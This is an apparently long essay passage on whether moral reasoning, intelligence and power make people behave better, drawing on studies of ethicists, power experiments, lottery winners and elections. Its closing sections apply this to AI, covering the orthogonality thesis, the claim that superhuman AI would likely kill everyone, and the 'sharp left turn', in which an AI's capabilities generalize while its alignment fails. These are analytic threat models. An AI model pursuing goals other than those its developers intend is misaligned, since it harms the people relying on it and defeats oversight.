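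Internalism allows for a large gap between moral judgment and conduct, since a person can be motivated to do what she judges right and still not do it because she is hungry or in a hurry. Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), allows for an even larger gap. He argues that a moral judgment must motivate a person only insofar as she is practically rational, so someone with severe depression might judge that she ought to help and have no motivation to do so.

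Surveys of conduct can't settle whether moral judgments necessarily motivate the people who make them. If a professor condemns eating meat and then orders a burger without any reluctance, an externalist will say that he made the judgment but it didn't motivate him. An internalist can answer that he never made the judgment and was only saying the words, like the actor in Aristotle's comparison.

### Five explanations for the ethicists

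In *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013) offer five explanations of why ethicists behave no better than other professors, but decline to choose among them.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks people usually feel at once that something is right or wrong, then look for arguments to support that feeling, much as a lawyer defends a client. If he is right, ethicists should argue unusually well but behave like everybody else. Haidt's best-known evidence is a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using contraception, and come to no harm. Many people insist that this was wrong even after an interviewer has rebutted each of their reasons. But Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, found that many people don't believe the siblings were unharmed, in which case the interviewer had not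 really rebutted their reasons.

An extreme version of Haidt's view, in which people adopt principles only to excuse what they already do, also fits the ethicists badly, because such people would not condemn eating meat and then eat it. Haidt does not claim that reasoning is powerless. Rust and Schwitzgebel point out that ethicists' stricter opinions are hard to explain unless argument had some influence on them. In an earlier draft, *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Rationalist Delusion* (2013), they add that intuitions can respond to reasons too. A buyer may feel uneasy about a contract before she can say which clause is bothering her.

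Ethicists may instead improve only on the few practical questions they study closely. Someone who has spent years on famine relief might give more and still ignore emails, because they haven't studied whether to answer them. If so, ethicists should behave better in narrow areas, and should differ from other people more in opinion than in behaviour, since accepting a principle is easier than living by it. The tidy audiences at environmental ethics sessions fit this prediction, as do the students who bought less meat after a class on eating meat. But good conduct in one area might make people feel entitled to lapse in another. Experiments on this have had mixed results. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that people sometimes balance a good act with a bad one and sometimes carry on as they began.

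A third possibility is that moral reasoning makes people's conduct more permissible without making it better on average. Rust and Schwitzgebel imagine a man on the sofa while his spouse washes the dishes. He knows it would be better to help, so he wonders whether he may stay put. If reflection persuades him to help about as often as it persuades him that he needn't, he will avoid real wrongs but do fewer kindnesses beyond his duty, and his average will stay the same. Testing this would require measuring clearly impermissible acts, and most of the acts researchers have counted are not clearly impermissible. Missing library books come closest, and ethicists looked worse on that measure. The explanation would still hold if keeping library books were permissible more often than people think, but Rust and Schwitzgebel admit that this would be a convenient assumption.

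Another explanation is that ethicists start with weak moral intuitions and that reasoning brings their conduct up to average. If so, they should behave better than others where ordinary intuition is a poor guide, perhaps about animals or distant poverty, and worse in everyday courtesy. They have not seemed less courteous at conferences or in answering students, which counts against this explanation, though not decisively.

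Finally, moral reasoning may do a great deal of good and just as much harm. One professor decides on reflection that she should vote, and does, while another comes up with a clever argument for keeping a library book. Rust and Schwitzgebel expect the harm mainly where an act is tempting and most people rightly condemn it, and the benefit where common opinion is mistaken.

Three of these explanations require opposing effects to cancel out by coincidence. Reflection would have to permit as much as it forbids, exactly make up for weak intuitions, or corrupt people as often as it improves them. That could happen by luck on one measure, but ethicists and other philosophers behaved similarly on most of the measures taken separately.

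In *Aiming for Moral Mediocrity* (2019), Schwitzgebel suggests that most people aim to be about as good as their peers. A philosopher who becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong then concludes that she and her peers are behaving worse than she had thought. Her position among them hasn't changed, so she feels little pressure to act. This predicts stricter opinions but ordinary conduct, which is roughly what the American survey found.

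Public goods games offer some independent support for the idea that people aim at moral mediocrity. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr asked players how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others. About half gave more the more the others gave, and about a third gave nothing regardless. The students who pledged to give up factory-farmed meat also seem to have watched one another. But people can match others out of fairness, or because they take others' behaviour as a clue to what is right, without aiming at mediocrity. A better test would be to tell some ethicists truthfully that their colleagues give more to charity than the ethicists had supposed, then see whether they give more themselves.

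### Are able people better at rationalising?

People who reason well are presumably also good at finding excuses. If reasoning ability mainly helped people justify what they already wanted, it would erode their values, as some critics of learning have feared. Psychologists have studied the related question of whether intelligent people are more biased towards their own side of an argument.

Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013), in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, reviewed several kinds of experiments and found that intelligence had very little relation to myside bias. In one of their experiments, American students read that a car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78 per cent thought the United States should ban the car when it was German, but only about 51 per cent thought Germany should ban it when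 it was an American Ford. Students with high SAT scores were about as biased as the rest.

In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) showed about 1,100 American adults the results of an invented trial of a skin cream. Among patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Patients did worse with the cream, since 75 per cent improved with it and 84 per cent without it, but it looks effective because 223 is much the largest number. People who were good with numbers more often interpreted the results correctly.

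Other participants saw the same numbers presented as evidence about whether banning concealed handguns reduces crime. These participants did better when the correct answer suited their politics, by about 25 percentage points among the less numerate and about 45 among the highly numerate. Kahan and colleagues think numerate people did the harder arithmetic only when they disliked the answer that first seemed right.

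Later studies have mostly failed to confirm that numeracy makes the bias worse. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning in a Western European Sample*, gave 746 people similar figures about immigration. They found the political bias but no sign that it was larger among more numerate people. Lind, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022), in *Motivated Reasoning When Assessing the Effects of Refugee Intake*, found that more numerate Swedes were less biased. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no link between numeracy and the bias in *No Association Between Numerical Ability and Politically Motivated Reasoning in a Large US Probability Sample*.

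The bias may also be more reasonable than it looks. Someone who has read ten good studies showing that a policy works has reason to check the eleventh more carefully if its results conflict with the others. The experiments can't easily separate such caution from wishful thinking, because people with different politics have usually read different things.

Training in philosophy doesn't seem to protect people's moral judgments from irrelevant influences. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and other people pairs of dilemmas in varying order. In one pair, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody intervenes. One version involves diverting the trolley towards one person, and the other involves pushing a man into its path. People judged diverting the trolley more harshly when they had just read about pushing the man. The order affected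 philosophers as much as everyone else.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman then asked about general principles, such as whether it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect. The order in which the philosophers had seen the dilemmas also influenced which principles they endorsed. Rust and Schwitzgebel take this as a sign that philosophers, and perhaps ethicists especially, are prone to adopt principles that justify judgments they have already made. In a follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found the same susceptibility even in philosophers who said they had settled views on such cases. Encouraging people to reflect first did not remove it.

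None of these experiments gave participants a selfish reason to prefer one answer, so they test only part of the worry. The Israeli soldiers did have a selfish reason to lie, and the abler soldiers lied less. Abler people may endorse common moral intuitions a little less strongly, but intelligence seems to have little effect on partiality, and there is no good evidence that abler people use it to talk themselves into treating others worse.

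### Slow change through public argument

A person reasoning alone has nobody to challenge his excuses. Haidt thinks people seldom overturn their own intuitions by private reflection but can change their minds when others argue with them. Discussion helps with logic puzzles. In *Collaborative Reasoning*, Moshman and Geil (1998) gave students a well-known puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Only 9 per cent of those working alone solved it, compared with 75 per cent of small groups. Once somebody explains the answer, the others can see that it is right. Moral disagreements rarely end so neatly, but a group can still expose contradictions that each member would have overlooked in their own reasoning.

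In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Singer argues that this kind of exchange widens people's concern over generations. Evolution gave humans sympathy for relatives and for partners who return favours. When they began to justify their conduct to the rest of their group, "because it benefits me" would not persuade anyone, so they had to offer reasons that others could accept. Such reasons treat the speaker's interests as no more important than anyone else's in the group. Someone then asks why only this group counts, and it is hard to give an answer that an outsider would have to accept. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because people who step on can't tell in advance how far it will take them.

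The weak point in Singer's account is the step from offering impartial reasons to caring about them. A slave owner could praise equality in public and still keep his slaves. For such arguments to change conduct, people must dislike being inconsistent or fear that others will notice, and that fear has nothing to do with their values. The account explains fairly well why moral arguments tend to move towards including more people, but it is less clear how much of the change in conduct those arguments cause.

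In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Steven Pinker says he thinks better abstract reasoning helped to reduce violence and extend rights after the Second World War. Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about 3 points a decade during the twentieth century, mostly on questions that require abstract reasoning. Pinker suggests that people used to abstract thinking find it easier to imagine themselves in someone else's position, and harder to defend a rule that favours their own tribe. As evidence, he cites the lower rates of violent crime among more intelligent people and research in which they cooperate more, including Jones's on universities and Burks's on truck drivers.

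That evidence compares individuals at one time, and most of it could be explained by factors already discussed, such as better foresight and having more to lose. Differences between individuals also do not always carry over to whole populations. For example, better-educated people vote more, yet civic engagement fell as schooling spread.

The timing also fits Pinker's argument poorly. The American homicide rate roughly doubled between the early 1960s and 1980, while test scores were rising. In Norway, scores began to fall among men born after the mid-1970s (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018, *Flynn Effect and Its Reversal Are Both Environmentally Caused*), but the country stayed peaceful. Pinker can fairly answer that many things affect violence and that he claims only a contribution from reasoning, but this makes the contribution very hard to detect. Homicide in Europe had also fallen enormously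 before 1900. Pinker attributes that fall largely to stronger states and growing trade, which could also account for some of the later decline.

Some researchers also dispute how peaceful the period has been. In *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2016) argue that very large wars are so rare that seven decades without one are too few to show that the risk has fallen.

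The British campaign against the slave trade is a better case for Singer, because the arguments came first and we can trace their effect on some people. In 1785 Thomas Clarkson, a Cambridge student, won an essay competition on whether it is lawful to enslave people against their will. He had entered for the prize, but as he rode to London afterwards, he could not stop thinking that if his essay was true, somebody ought to end the trade. He spent most of his life working to end it. He estimated that about 300,000 people gave up West Indian sugar in the early 1790s, and Parliament banned the trade in 1807.

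Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery as it became less useful to its economy, which would mean moral argument played only a minor part. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still valuable when Parliament abolished it. If Drescher is right, Britain acted against its economic interest, and a change in moral views is a likely reason.

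Clarkson was unusual, because most people who write a good essay on a moral question go back to their ordinary lives. But if Schwitzgebel is right that people try to match their peers, an argument may need to persuade only enough people to change what their neighbours regard as normal. A family that gave up sugar in 1792 because everybody in their chapel had done so may have cared no more about enslaved people than before, but their children grew up hearing slavery called a crime at home.

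## How do gains in power differ from gains in competence?

How much good or harm people do depends on both what they want and how many others they can affect. Clarkson could persuade families to stop buying sugar, but only Parliament could stop the slave ships.

A small model helps keep power apart from values and competence. Let *w* be a manager's willingness to harm, meaning the chance in a given year that she does something that benefits her and hurts everybody who works for her. Let *R* be her reach, the number of people who work for her. The expected number of people she harms in a year is

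*H* = *wR*.

Suppose she starts with 100 staff and a willingness of 2 per cent, so that *H* is 2. Ten years later she has become more considerate and her willingness has halved to 1 per cent, but she now runs a company of 1,000. *H* is now 10, so she is more dangerous than before even though she is a better person.

If reach grows by a factor of *k*, expected harm falls only if willingness drops below 1/*k* of its old level. The manager's willingness would have had to fall below 0.2 per cent. Almost nothing researchers have tested changes conduct that much. The investment advisers who took the exam with more ethics in it were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct, and giving each of them a third more clients would cancel the benefit.

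People also do harm by mistake. If *e* is the chance of that, the formula becomes *H* = (*w* + *e*)*R*. Competence lowers *e*, as when a surgeon learns to operate with fewer errors, or when more able players in repeated games ruin fewer partnerships by mistake. As long as reach stays the same, other people are safer when a person becomes more competent, even if she cares no more about them. But competent people tend to get promoted, which increases their reach and can offset the gain in safety.

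The model includes only harm, but a manager with ten times the staff can also do ten times as much good. It also treats willingness to do harm as separate from reach, although having power may make people more willing. In the shopkeeper's inequality, *g* > *pL* + *c*, power can raise *g* or reduce *pL* without changing anyone's values. It might also lower *c*, if people with power come to care less about those below them. Researchers have tested this by giving power to people at random, so that those with and without it have the same ability and prior values on average.

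### Handing out power in the laboratory

David Kipnis reported an early experiment of this kind in *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972). He asked 28 business students to manage workers they could not see. Half could raise or cut the workers' pay and transfer them, while the others could only use persuasion. The workers did not exist, and Kipnis had fixed their output in advance, so both groups of managers were judging the same performance.

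*Replication of Kipnis’ “Does Power Corrupt?”* (MacLellan, 2013) reports that the managers with powers relied on persuasion in only 32 of 198 attempts to influence a worker. They also rated their workers lower than the other managers did, and were more likely to think the workers made an effort for an external reason, such as pay. Only 35 per cent of them wanted to meet a worker for coffee, compared with 79 per cent of the other managers.

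Offering a worker more money is not corrupt, so the managers' use of their powers is weak evidence about their morals. The low ratings are more worrying, because a boss who thinks people work only for the money may find it easier to treat them badly. But each group had 14 managers, so the difference over coffee was about six people. MacLellan's attempt to repeat the study had only seven participants. He reports that they hardly ever used their powers, but he seems to have counted only threats, since everyone who could offer a raise did.

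Sturm and Antonakis (2014), in *Interpersonal Power*, define power as having the discretion and the means to enforce one's will over others, who cannot do the same in return. They criticise much of the research on power, in which psychologists ask participants to recall having power or to play a boss, because participants may then behave as they think a boss is supposed to.

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave Swiss business students real power over one another's money. They chose 162 leaders at random and never mentioned power. By default, a leader received 220 points and each follower 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that each follower gained 20, or take 50 extra points while the followers lost 60 in total. Some leaders had one follower and some had three. Some also had a fourth option, which gave the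 leader 150 extra points and took 180 from the followers.

*Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) repeated the experiment with 149 leaders at another European university. The table shows how many leaders enriched themselves at their followers' expense. The Swiss figures are estimates from a statistical model, and the others are counts.

| Leader's position | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
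|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

The extra option made leaders more selfish in both experiments, but the extra followers did so only in the first. Even in that experiment, the number of followers may have affected leaders for a reason other than power. The total loss was always 60 points, so a single follower dropped from 190 to 130, while three followers dropped only to 170 each. A leader who hates to see anybody do badly would find it easier to impose the loss on three followers than on one.

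The effect of the fourth option is harder to explain away. Bendahan and colleagues kept the leader's gain at five-sixths of the followers' loss throughout. Suppose a leader counts each point her followers lose as worth *a* of her own. She takes the 50 points if 50 > 60*a*, and the 150 points if 150 > 180*a*. Each condition holds only when *a* is below 0.83, so a leader who refused the old option should also refuse the new one. Bendahan and colleagues suggest that power reduces the discomfort of breaking a social norm, which would mean a lower *a*.

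But people may not feel guilt in proportion to the damage. If taking any amount unfairly bothers a leader as much as losing 100 points would, she will turn down 50 points and accept 150. Her values haven't changed, only the size of the temptation. Fear of punishment can't explain the difference, because the leaders were anonymous and their followers could do nothing to them.

In their second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues first asked 270 students what a responsible leader should do. Only 3 per cent chose the selfish option, and everybody was told this result. Then 168 leaders divided money in three stages of five rounds each. All began with one follower. In the second stage, 72 leaders got two more followers, and in the third they also got the very selfish option.

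Among the leaders whose power grew, the estimated chance of acting selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 per cent to 25 and then to 39. Among those whose power did not grow, it stayed between 13 and 15 per cent. Some leaders had said beforehand that a leader should not take the selfish option. Of these, 47 per cent in the low-power group never took it in the last two stages, compared with 19 per cent in the high-power group. The high-power group seems to have been a little more selfish from the start, probably by chance, so its rise in selfishness over time is better evidence of power's effect than the difference between the groups.

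More intelligent leaders don't seem to have resisted any better. Bendahan and colleagues tested intelligence, and it is not among the traits that they name as predicting how much more selfish people became. (Higher testosterone is, among leaders who gained power, but that finding needs confirming.)

### Does power reveal values or change them?

*Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) found that power makes some people worse and others better. This is what should happen if power only frees people to act on the values they already have. If it changed their values, it should make most people worse. The study measured moral identity, the extent to which being caring, fair or generous is central to how people see themselves.

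According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts*, 102 undergraduates wrote about either an ordinary day or a time when they had felt powerful. Each then took between zero and ten points from a pool of 500 they believed they shared with others. Each point improved the student's own chance of winning $100, but if the group took too many, nobody could win. After writing about an ordinary day, students took about 6.5 points regardless of their moral identity. After writing about power, those with a weak moral identity took 7.5 and those with a strong one took 5.5.

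DeCelles and colleagues also surveyed 173 working adults. Among those with a weak moral identity, more assertive people were more likely to say they had cheated their employer in the past week, but among those with a strong moral identity, they were less likely to say so.

These students only remembered having power, a method that Sturm and Antonakis distrust. Students who think of themselves as caring may also have remembered different occasions from the others, such as looking after younger children at a summer camp, and the memory of responsibility could have made them more generous. Something similar may explain why, as the science magazine Nautilus reports, feeling powerful made European Americans more selfish and Asian Americans less selfish.

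The pattern was different in the Swiss experiment, where leaders had real power. Leaders who scored higher on an honesty questionnaire took less at first, but gaining power affected them about as much as it affected everyone else. This is evidence against the idea that good people are immune to the effects of power, though honesty and moral identity are different traits. PubMed, an index of medical research, lists no retraction of the paper by DeCelles and colleagues, and there is no sign that journals have retracted the other experiments on power.

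Power may also change how people see those around them. In an experiment described on a London School of Economics blog, employees reported treating colleagues more abusively on days when researchers had made them feel powerful. They also felt others were ruder to them on those days. Someone who sees more disrespect may snap at people more often without caring any less about them.

Giurge and colleagues tested for a change in moral thinking by giving leaders the Defining Issues Test after telling them about their role but before they divided the money. Leaders with three followers scored about 6.6 points, or half a standard deviation, lower than those with one. That is a large difference, given that they had authority over only two more strangers and only for a few minutes. Yet, as often happens, the difference in test scores did not extend to conduct, and these leaders were no more selfish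 with the money.

None of these experiments ran long enough to show a lasting change in values. Researchers could test for one by taking the power away again. If leaders went straight back to treating their followers as they had before, power had probably changed only their opportunities, but if they stayed selfish, it had probably changed their values.

### Are the rich less ethical?

Wealth is a common form of power. In 2012, Piff and colleagues reported that people of higher social class behave less ethically. They ran seven studies and found, for example, that drivers of expensive-looking cars were more likely to cut off other drivers at a junction, and that people the researchers made to feel higher in rank took more sweets meant for children. The work became famous, partly because many people already believed its conclusion.

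All seven studies supported the claim. Even if the claim were true and each study had a 60 per cent chance of detecting it, all seven would succeed only 3 per cent of the time (0.6⁷). This suggests that the researchers left some failures unreported, or tried several analyses and kept the most favourable one.

Jung, Smeets and colleagues (2023), in *Social status and unethical behavior*, repeated the two driving studies with larger samples and a plan registered in advance, and found no sign that people in expensive cars behaved worse. FORRT's *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists this attempt and two others, one that also failed and one with mixed results. The journal does not appear to have retracted the original paper, and a failed replication is not evidence of misconduct.

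Smeets's study covered only conduct on the road, and a car is a rough guide to its driver's wealth. The study therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one he gave the University of Amsterdam (2023), that "all people are equally evil, irrespective of the type of car they drive".

Large surveys have produced results opposite to Piff's. *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class on Prosocial Behavior* (Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle, 2015) used data on thousands of people, mostly in Germany and the United States. People of higher social class were more likely to give to charity and to volunteer, and they gave a larger share of their income. They were also more trusting and more trustworthy in a game with a stranger.

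Even so, the rich may not care more about other people. In a Dutch experiment published in 2021, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop put wrongly addressed envelopes, some visibly containing cash, through the doors of rich and poor households. Rich households returned more of the envelopes, but the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for the poor's greater need for the money and the strain of being short of it. In terms of the shopkeeper's inequality, the two groups had much the same *c*, but the cash was a larger *g* for the poor.

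### Windfalls and narrow elections

Rich people differ from poor people in upbringing, education and much else. Sudden gains in wealth allow a better comparison, because they increase a person's power without increasing their competence.

In 2023 Dwyer and colleagues published *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?*, a study of 200 people in seven countries who had each received $10,000 from a pair of wealthy donors. They could spend it almost as they liked. On average they spent more than $6,400 on things that benefited other people, including nearly $1,700 in gifts to charity. Half had to announce their spending on Twitter and half had to keep it private, but the two groups were about equally generous.

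This is strong evidence that a windfall does not immediately make people selfish, but weaker evidence of how generous people are in general. The participants had volunteered through social media and knew that researchers would read the accounts of their spending. Spending on others also included family meals. And people may feel that they ought to share a large gift from a stranger, but not their salary.

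Lottery prizes can be much larger, and chance decides who wins them. *Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2023) matched Swedish lottery players to court records. Winning more money had no detectable effect on whether a player was later convicted of a crime, and the estimates ruled out a reduction even a fifth as large as the usual crime gap between rich and poor. Wealth by itself therefore seems neither to lead people into crime nor to keep them out of it, and most of the gap in recorded crime has other causes.

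Lottery winners change some opinions in their own favour. Doherty, Gerber and Green (2006) surveyed 342 American winners and found that those with larger prizes were more hostile to inheritance taxes, though their broader political views hardly differed.

Unlike money, which gives people choices, public office gives them authority over others. Narrow elections assign office almost at random, because candidates who win by a few dozen votes are on average much like those who lose by a few dozen. If the winners later become richer than the losers, holding office is probably the reason.

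*MPs for Sale?* (Eggers and Hainmueller, 2009) used this method on British candidates of the postwar decades, comparing the estates they left. Winning a seat roughly doubled a Conservative's estate but had no detectable effect on a Labour candidate's. The Conservatives seem to have gained mainly through directorships and other outside jobs, which were legal. Labour members may have disapproved of such jobs, or companies may not have offered them any.

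In India, Fisman, Schulz and Vig (2014) found that election winners' assets grew 3 to 5 percentage points a year faster than those of the runners-up. Ministers accounted for the gain, with asset growth 13 to 29 points faster, while ordinary legislators gained little. Ministers have far more favours to sell than ordinary legislators, so the pattern looks more like corruption than the British pattern does, although the asset declarations cannot prove it.

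Querubín and Snyder (2013) compared narrow winners and losers of elections to the United States Congress between 1850 and 1880. Winners grew unusually rich only in the first half of the 1860s, when the Civil War sharply increased government spending and left the press and other watchdogs with less time to examine congressmen's finances. Voters are unlikely to have elected greedier people in just those years, so the same kind of men probably behaved differently because there was more to take and less chance of getting caught.

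### Able people in powerful positions

Elections seldom give power to people at random. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, looked up Swedish politicians in the enlistment records that Elinder and Erixson used. Politicians had scored higher than the people they represented on the intelligence test and on the army psychologist's rating of their suitability to lead. They also scored higher than their siblings, so family background can't fully explain the difference.

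Voters presumably benefit from having capable representatives, but selecting for ability gives more power to able people, including the few who would misuse it. Suppose an able man has a 5 per cent chance of winning an office in which he can affect 1,000 people, while a less able man has a 1 per cent chance. Outside office, each can affect 10. On average, the able man can then affect about 60 people and the other man about 20. Even if the able man is half as willing to harm others (1 per cent against 2), he harms more people on average, about 0.6 against 0.4.

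On 20 January 1942, fifteen senior German officials met in a villa beside the Wannsee, a lake in Berlin, to coordinate the deportation and murder of Europe's Jews. Their minutes listed some 11 million people as targets. Eight of the fifteen officials held doctorates, most of them in law.

That shows that a good education does not always prevent people from taking part in mass murder, but not that education made these men worse. The German state recruited its senior officials largely from law graduates, so almost any meeting at that level would have included several people with doctorates. To learn whether education affected people's willingness to take part, we would need to compare educated and uneducated people who had the same opportunity to do so.

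The medical profession gives a somewhat better comparison, because it includes everyone with the same training, not only those who rose to the top. The historian Michael Kater estimates in *Doctors Under Hitler* (1989) that about 45 per cent of German doctors joined the Nazi Party, a far higher share than among German adults in general. But membership helped a doctor's career, particularly after the regime drove Jewish doctors out of their posts, so doctors had more to gain from joining than farm labourers did. Medical training did not stop these doctors from joining, but the figures don't show whether they cared less about the victims than other Germans did.

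A less educated man who shared the Wannsee officials' views might have beaten a neighbour or denounced a shopkeeper, while the officials could use railways, courts and ministries. People who say that the educated commit the worst crimes may be mistaking this greater power for worse character.

### Should people become cleverer before they become kinder?

Cognitive enhancement uses drugs, implants or genetic changes to improve memory, attention or reasoning. In *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that it would speed up science, and that science keeps making it easier for small groups to build weapons that could kill millions. They also think that harming people is generally easier than helping them to the same extent. For example, one person with a gun can kill a crowd in minutes, but hardly anyone ever has the chance to save that many people.

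Their argument doesn't require clever people to be wicked. Imagine that one person in ten million would release a deadly virus if he could. If only 1,000 people have the skill to make one, the chance that at least one of them would use it is about 0.01 per cent. If enhancement and better technology give the skill to ten million people, the chance is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ 63 per cent.

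Suppose that enhancement also improves people's morals, so that only one person in twenty million would do it. The chance that someone does it is still about 39 per cent. Average conduct could therefore improve a good deal while everyone ends up in much greater danger than before.

Persson and Savulescu conclude that research on enhancing people's intelligence should go together with research on enhancing their moral character, perhaps with drugs. They admit that effective methods are probably a long way off. They also say cognitive enhancement has benefits, and do not claim to have shown that its dangers outweigh them.

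John Harris replied in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that reasoning is the main route to moral improvement. A racist usually holds false beliefs about other races, and Harris thinks education and better thinking are the way to correct them. Strengthening an emotion such as sympathy or aversion to violence could do harm, since people sometimes need to use force, for instance to stop a murderer. He therefore expects more from parents, schools and general cognitive enhancement than from any drug meant to improve morals. He also fears that a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would take away people's freedom to choose what is right.

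Persson and Savulescu answer that moral enhancement needn't remove anyone's freedom. Someone too kind to torture a cat is no less free than someone tempted to do it. This seems right if the enhancement only strengthens motives that decent people already have, but it would not justify a device that took over whenever someone was about to do wrong.

The human evidence gives Harris only modest support. More intelligent soldiers were more honest about their die rolls, and more intelligent Swedes gave more to charity. But these differences may come largely from self-control or convenience, and none is large enough to offset a tenfold gain in reach. Ethics professors reason about morals for a living but don't behave noticeably better. Harris could fairly say that nobody has yet tested a large increase in intelligence, and that the most important effects of reasoning, such as the end of the slave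 trade, take generations to appear.

The drugs have worked no better so far. Persson and Savulescu discuss oxytocin, a hormone that early experiments had linked to trust. *Does Oxytocin Increase Trust in Humans?* (Nave, Camerer and McCullough, 2015) reviewed the later studies and found no reliable effect.

A stronger reply for Harris is that cleverer people would also be better at defence. If enhanced scientists could detect a new virus within days and produce a vaccine within weeks, a terrorist who released it might infect thousands of people instead of millions. In the model, this reduces *R* for everyone with bad intentions, whatever happens to *w*. The effect of enhancement on the world's safety would then depend on whether defenders gain more from it than attackers do. That could easily vary by weapon, since nothing protects a city from a nuclear bomb the way a vaccine can protect it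 from a virus.

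## What does the human evidence imply for AI systems?

Nobody has yet made a person much more intelligent, but AI developers keep releasing more capable systems. Most of these are large language models, which learn to predict text from a vast amount of human writing. Developers then train them by rewarding correct solutions to hard problems and answers that people approve of. People who disagree about whether more capable systems will also behave well often argue from human cases.

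The economist Scott Sumner thinks rising intelligence has made agents more ethical and is cautiously optimistic that this will continue when AI surpasses humans, according to *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?*, a sceptical reply to him. The reply adds that the history of life shows similar trends, such as single cells coming to cooperate in larger bodies. *Golden Rule and AGI*, an essay on a personal website, cites research linking human intelligence with altruism and suggests that smarter beings discover that treating others well is the best policy.

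But if a clever being is kind only because kindness benefits it, it will stop being kind when that changes, as Kant's shopkeeper might stop charging fair prices. The hopeful argument depends on evidence that intelligence makes people care more about others even when they have nothing to gain. The closest evidence comes from the Israeli soldiers who reported unseen die rolls, but they may have differed in self-control rather than values. The cells don't support the argument, because they have no intelligence and share nearly all their genes, so a cell that dies for the body still helps to pass those genes on.

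### Can any goal go with any level of intelligence?

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the best-known reason to doubt that kindness will come with intelligence. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means competence, which a machine could use to count the grains of sand on an island or to cure disease.

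Bostrom allows some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also says the thesis is about what is possible, and does not imply that developers could easily give a machine whatever goal they liked.

Even a strong correlation between intelligence and kindness in people would therefore not refute the thesis. A single brilliant person with terrible aims is an example in its favour. But human cases can give it only limited support, because people's goals differ so little. Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill, whose personalities seem vastly different to us but whose brains were nearly identical. He thinks all human minds form a small cluster among possible minds.

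Some critics think that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is right. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues that an AI able to take over the world would have to know mathematics, and that if it can discover mathematical truths, which nobody can see or touch, it should be able to discover moral truths too. *The domain of orthogonality* adds that if moral truths motivate whoever understands them, many combinations of high intelligence and bad goals are impossible.

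Bostrom answers that an agent could be excellent at planning and still lack a faculty needed to fully understand moral truths. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considers this irrational, but the man could still plan perfectly well for the other days. An agent might also understand what is right but have a stronger desire to do something else.

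Human studies would support the critics only if they showed that people who understand morality better also behave better. The closest test is of ethics professors, who judged some acts more strictly than their colleagues but behaved about the same, which is mild evidence against that link. A critic could reply that ethicists disagree too much for all of them to have grasped the moral truth. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* also presents it as somewhat reassuring that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, discussed morality as coherently as other subjects. The ethicists' record weakens this argument, because skill at discussing morality is a poor guide to conduct even in people.

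Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believe that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they grant that at least some people become kinder as they learn and reflect. But they regard this as a fact about humans that needn't hold for other minds.

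Yudkowsky and Soares explain this by distinguishing what a mind wants from what it wants to want. For example, a man may enjoy humiliating his rivals but wish he didn't, and reflection can help him become the person he would like to be. They expect an AI's wishes about its own wants to be as strange as the wants themselves, so reflection would still leave it with strange wants. An AI that wanted only to build tiny titanium cubes would have no reason to start caring about justice, because it would then build fewer cubes.

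Human studies can provide little evidence for or against this argument, because it fits either result. If greater ability leaves people's values unchanged, people resemble the cube builder, and if it refines those values, Yudkowsky and Soares can say that people already wanted to be better. The argument depends mainly on the premise that training will give AI systems strange wants, so evidence about training matters more.

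### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts more specifically that some AI system will eventually become able to master fields such as physics and bioengineering without being trained specifically for its most impressive feats. He thinks its abilities will carry over to new situations but its alignment, meaning its pursuit of the goals its developers intend, will not. He calls this change a "sharp left turn".

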